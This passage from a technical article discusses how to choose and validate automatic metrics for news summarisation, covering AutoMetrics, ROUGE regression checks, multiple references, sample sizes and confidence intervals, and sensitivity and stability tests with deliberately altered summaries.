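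The abstract reports an improvement of up to 33.4% over a plain judge, and the paper attributes that figure to the product descriptions. But the improvement calculated from the printed correlations is 40% for Qwen3-32B and more than 100% for GPT-4o mini.

Accuracy levelled off at about 80 human ratings on the three datasets large enough to test this. With fewer ratings, including existing metrics could lower accuracy, because a few of the dozens of candidates will match the ratings by chance. AutoMetrics therefore uses only its generated evaluators when there are fewer than 80 ratings. Combining metrics can fail badly on a small sample, as it did for MetaMetrics, which fits a more flexible model to existing metrics alone.

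Ryan and colleagues also found that evaluators built with one model did worse when run on another. A developer whose model is withdrawn would have to refit the evaluator for a new one, which is another reason to keep the rated texts.

### Jobs that still suit ROUGE and BERTScore

ROUGE is still useful for regression checks, which test whether a software change has broken a working summariser. The articles, references and system stay the same, so much of what makes ROUGE unfair when comparing different systems cancels out. If a bug cuts every summary off halfway, a 13-word summary that matched its reference perfectly might now stop after six words. Its ROUGE-1 F1 would fall from 1.00 to 0.63, and an automatic test would catch that within seconds at no cost.

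The same test would miss a wrong month. Changing "May" to "March" in one such summary lowers its score to 0.92 but reduces the average over 100 summaries by less than 0.001. A stable ROUGE score therefore doesn't show that the summaries are still accurate. A rise of half a point doesn't show that they have improved either, because ROUGE ranks systems with such close scores little better than chance.

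The other clear case for using reference-based metrics is comparison with older papers, many of which report only those metrics. The comparison is valid only if the new scores use the same test articles, references and ROUGE settings. It also tends to favour older systems that were trained on the same references.

Reference-based metrics also suit very large comparisons. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* uses them instead of prompted judges because they are cheaper and easier to reproduce. It replaces the datasets' own references with summaries written by language models. This avoids the worst references, but it may favour systems that write like the models that produced the new ones.

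Adding more references doesn't reliably improve metrics' agreement with people when scoring current systems. *References Matter* (2025) found that it did on SummEval's older summaries. On GUMSum, whose summaries come from large language models, extra references made no difference or slightly lowered agreement, though correlations there were generally lower to begin with.

### A small validation study

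Published correlations can't settle which metric suits a particular product, but a few days of human rating can give a rough answer. A developer could reasonably use 50 recent articles and four summaries of each, from the systems they are choosing between. Three people who know what the readers need would rate all 200 summaries without knowing which system wrote them. At three minutes each, the 600 ratings would take 30 hours in total.

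The first step is to check whether the human raters agree with each other. If their Krippendorff's alpha is below about 0.2, the instructions need rewriting before any metric can be tested against the ratings. Twenty of the articles, with their 80 summaries, can then be used to adjust prompts or fit a combination like AutoMetrics. The other 30 articles are held back until the end, because a prompt will look better on the texts used to adjust it.

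The sample size determines how much the result can show. If a metric's true Pearson correlation is 0.5, a typical study would report roughly these 95% intervals:

| Rated summaries | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 120 | 0.35 to 0.62 |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| 400 | 0.42 to 0.57 |

These intervals assume independent summaries, so they will usually be somewhat wider if the test set has four summaries of each article. With 120 test summaries, the study can distinguish a good metric from a useless one, but not a correlation of 0.50 from one of 0.55. Ranking whole systems requires far more than a handful of systems. In *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization* (2024), correlations of 0.67 to 0.8 between language models and people on clarity were not statistically significant. With five systems, even a Kendall correlation of 0.8 has a *p*-value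 of about 0.08.

A metric used to pick the best of several summaries should be judged by the share of summary pairs it orders the same way as the raters, and one used with a fixed pass mark by its average error. Bootstrapping gives a confidence interval for either measure, and for the difference between two metrics. Each bootstrap sample should draw whole articles with all their summaries, because summaries of the same article aren't independent.

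A developer should choose the more expensive metric only if the interval for the difference between the two metrics' correlations with human ratings lies above zero. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* reports correlations with human ratings of 0.275 for Llama-3-8B, with an interval of 0.145 to 0.405, and 0.340 for Qwen2.5-7B, with an interval of 0.178 to 0.491. The intervals overlap so much that Qwen's higher score could easily be due to chance. The two models' ratings correlated more strongly with each other than with the human ratings, so agreement from a second model can't replace a comparison with human ratings.

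ROUGE and a trivial baseline, such as summary length, are worth including among the candidates. If length does as well as a prompted judge, the judge may be rewarding length.

Ordinary summaries may contain too few factual errors to test for them, so the developer should plant some. Ryan and colleagues use a measure called sensitivity, the share of damaged texts that score lower than the originals:

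$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,s_i^{\text{damaged}} < s_i^{\text{original}}\,\big]$$

They pair sensitivity with stability, which is 1 minus the average change in score when a rewording leaves the quality the same. A metric needs both, because one that lowered its score after any edit, even a harmless one, would have perfect sensitivity. For the bridge summaries, the damaged version would change the month and the harmless one would replace "close" with "shut". Twenty planted errors can reveal a poor metric but are too few to show that a metric is good, because one that lowers its score for all 20 could still miss up to about 14% of such errors.
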